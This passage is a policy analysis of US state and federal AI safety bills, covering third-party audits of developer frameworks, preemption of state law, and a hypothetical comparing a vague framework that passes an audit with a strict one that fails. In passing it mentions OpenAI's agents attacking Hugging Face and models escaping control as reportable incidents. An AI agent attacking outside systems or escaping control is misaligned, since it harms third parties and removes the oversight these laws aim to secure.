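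**The Algorithmic Accountability Act.** Members of Congress have introduced versions of this federal bill since 2019, most recently in 2025, but none has passed. It would require companies above certain sizes, including those with more than $50 million in yearly revenue, to assess the impact of automated systems they use for important decisions. They would send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission, which would publish some of the information in a searchable database. The companies would assess themselves, without independent checks, but researchers would get a national list of who uses such systems and for what. New York City has never had a list like this, even for hiring tools.

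CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does have become law. It sees this as useful experimentation. The enacted laws add less to existing practice than their length suggests, because many leading developers were already publishing frameworks.

Other states are still considering audit and reporting rules. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require an audit, but CSIS describes it as far from final approval. A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, would require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Virginia has ordered a study of whether independent verifiers would be feasible, according to DLA Piper.

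### Federal bills in late 2026

Congress is considering several proposals, and they differ most on whether states could keep or pass stricter rules.

| Proposal | Stage | Outside check | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June | Licensed verifiers, twice a year | Overrides laws on developing AI models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July | Yearly audit, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Bars new state duties in three areas |
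| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September | Federal power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November | An outside check of developers' work | States may go further |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act on 4 June, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Federally licensed verifiers would have checked whether developers obeyed the law and whether their frameworks were adequate, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill's three-year override of state laws drew objections from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported.

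In July, the sponsors introduced a revised version of the part on frontier models as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require a large developer to have a yearly outside audit against its own framework, in wording almost identical to the Illinois act's. A very large developer would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate, and to report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. A developer counts as very large if, over three years, it earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

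To meet the lower threshold, a developer needs only $50 million in revenue over three years, but must also spend $1 billion on AI. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could therefore be a large developer under this bill yet avoid the heaviest duties in all three states.

The bill also fills some gaps in the state laws. Commerce Department officials would set minimum requirements for frameworks and receive an unredacted copy of any document that a developer redacts before publishing. A critical safety incident would include losing control of a model or having its weights stolen, even if no one was hurt. Under this definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. However, officials could raise the bill's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them, so they could not extend the bill to a smaller model that turned out to be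 dangerous.

In exchange, states could not create new duties on transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks, according to a summary by PRIA, a bill tracker. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois acts. States could still enforce general laws, such as the ones California is using against OpenAI.

The narrower override won over some critics. The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the revised bill, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. In another statement there, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further improvements. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) is more reserved. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House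 Energy and Commerce Committee.

The Senate draft goes further both in regulating AI companies and in limiting state regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block releases, and override state AI laws. The duty of care would restore something like the standard that California and New York gave up.

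The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, two Democrats and a Republican, are still writing the bill. The outline they published on 19 November includes safety frameworks, incident reports, fines and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. States would be free to go further. Sara Jacobs, one of the Democrats, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

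None of these proposals is likely to become law in its present form. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, which could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026).

### How a weak framework can pass and a strict one fail

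Suppose two large developers, Harbour and Summit, each release four models in 2028. Both publish frameworks that cover the ten topics Illinois requires, and both use the same test, in which a model makes 100 attempts at difficult steps in producing a biological weapon.

In its framework, Harbour says it will test models "as appropriate" and release them if senior managers consider the risk acceptable. Its fourth model succeeds in 30 of the 100 attempts. The managers meet, record that they consider the risk acceptable, and release the model.

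Summit promises much more, saying that outside experts will test every model for 30 days and that it will not release one that succeeds in more than five attempts. None of its models succeeds in more than three. But Summit is in a hurry, and it ends the outside testing after 20 days for three of the four releases.

The auditor finds minutes of the Harbour meeting and evidence of the test. Harbour did what it said it would do, so the auditor reports that it has substantially complied. Summit broke a clear promise in three of four releases, so the auditor reports material deviations and probably concludes that Summit has not substantially complied. Summit has 30 days to publish these findings, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the first release and possibly $3 million for each of the other two.

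Harbour can advertise that it passed its audit, even though its fourth model is the most dangerous of the eight. Summit, which failed, can pass next year by testing for the full 30 days, which would be the best outcome. It can also pass without testing any longer than it does now if it changes "30 days" to "as long as practicable" and publishes the new framework with a justification.

The auditor has some grounds to challenge Harbour. The act requires a framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, and a strict auditor might decide that "acceptable" is not a threshold. The auditor could also criticise Harbour's internal controls if the managers who approved the release were the ones who wanted to sell the model. But Harbour could reply that the act only requires it to describe its approach, which it has done.

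### Whose standard should the auditor apply?

Critics mainly argue that real frameworks already contain promises like Harbour's. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes one that begins "we may also solicit external expert input" and concludes that nobody can meaningfully audit it. A company keeps such a promise whether or not it consults an expert. Legal advice may make frameworks even vaguer, because an auditor, regulator or plaintiff can more easily prove that a company broke a precise commitment. Anthropic separated its legally binding framework from its more detailed voluntary policy before any state required an audit.

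Defenders of the Illinois approach reply that legislators do not yet know what to require instead. This is a strong argument against writing test scores into law, because experts still disagree about which tests measure danger, and a limit based on today's test could be meaningless for next year's models. The Digital Services Act also shows that a statutory standard leaves much undecided if it only requires companies to reduce risk.

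This argument is weaker against minimum requirements for the framework itself. A law could make each developer choose a measurable threshold, name who decides on releases, and say what it will do if a model crosses that threshold. Auditors could check all of this without agreeing on the best test for biological weapons. Harbour would then have to publish a number, and customers could compare it with Summit's.

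The shortage of auditors is a problem, but it may not last. NetChoice and other industry groups argued that the audit was premature because there were no certified auditors or established methods. Anthropic and OpenAI, which will probably have to pay for audits, endorsed the bill anyway. The NYU centre expects the delay until 2028 to give auditors time to prepare, and in Europe, demand from a new law did bring accounting firms into platform audits. There will also be few clients. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted only three models above the 10^26 threshold in May 2026, although the true figure is probably higher because some laboratories keep their computing secret. A few good teams might be enough, but replacing one that had grown too close to its clients would then be harder.

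Defenders also argue that publishing a promise makes it enforceable. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex partly supports them, because The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because the framework was public. But outsiders could not establish whether the model had the kind of autonomy that OpenAI said would trigger the safeguards. An auditor with access to the test records and staff might have been able to, even when applying OpenAI's own standard. An audit against a company's own promises is therefore more useful than disclosure alone, provided the promises are specific.

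The FRONTIER Act is meant to combine the two approaches, but its test of adequacy is difficult to apply. A verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Nobody can measure either well, and a company can always claim that its next model may help cure a disease. Each verifier would also propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, so a developer could look for the most lenient verifier. To counter this, the bill requires that a verifier lose its licence if the models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would help only if officials were willing to revoke a licence even when few other verifiers could take over the work.

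Illinois could improve its audit sooner. The NYU centre suggests that the state's emergency agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. The agency could use it to ask auditors to list every promise that is too vague to check and every promise the developer has weakened since the previous audit. Harbour would still pass, but its customers would know that it passed because its promises were vague or had been weakened.
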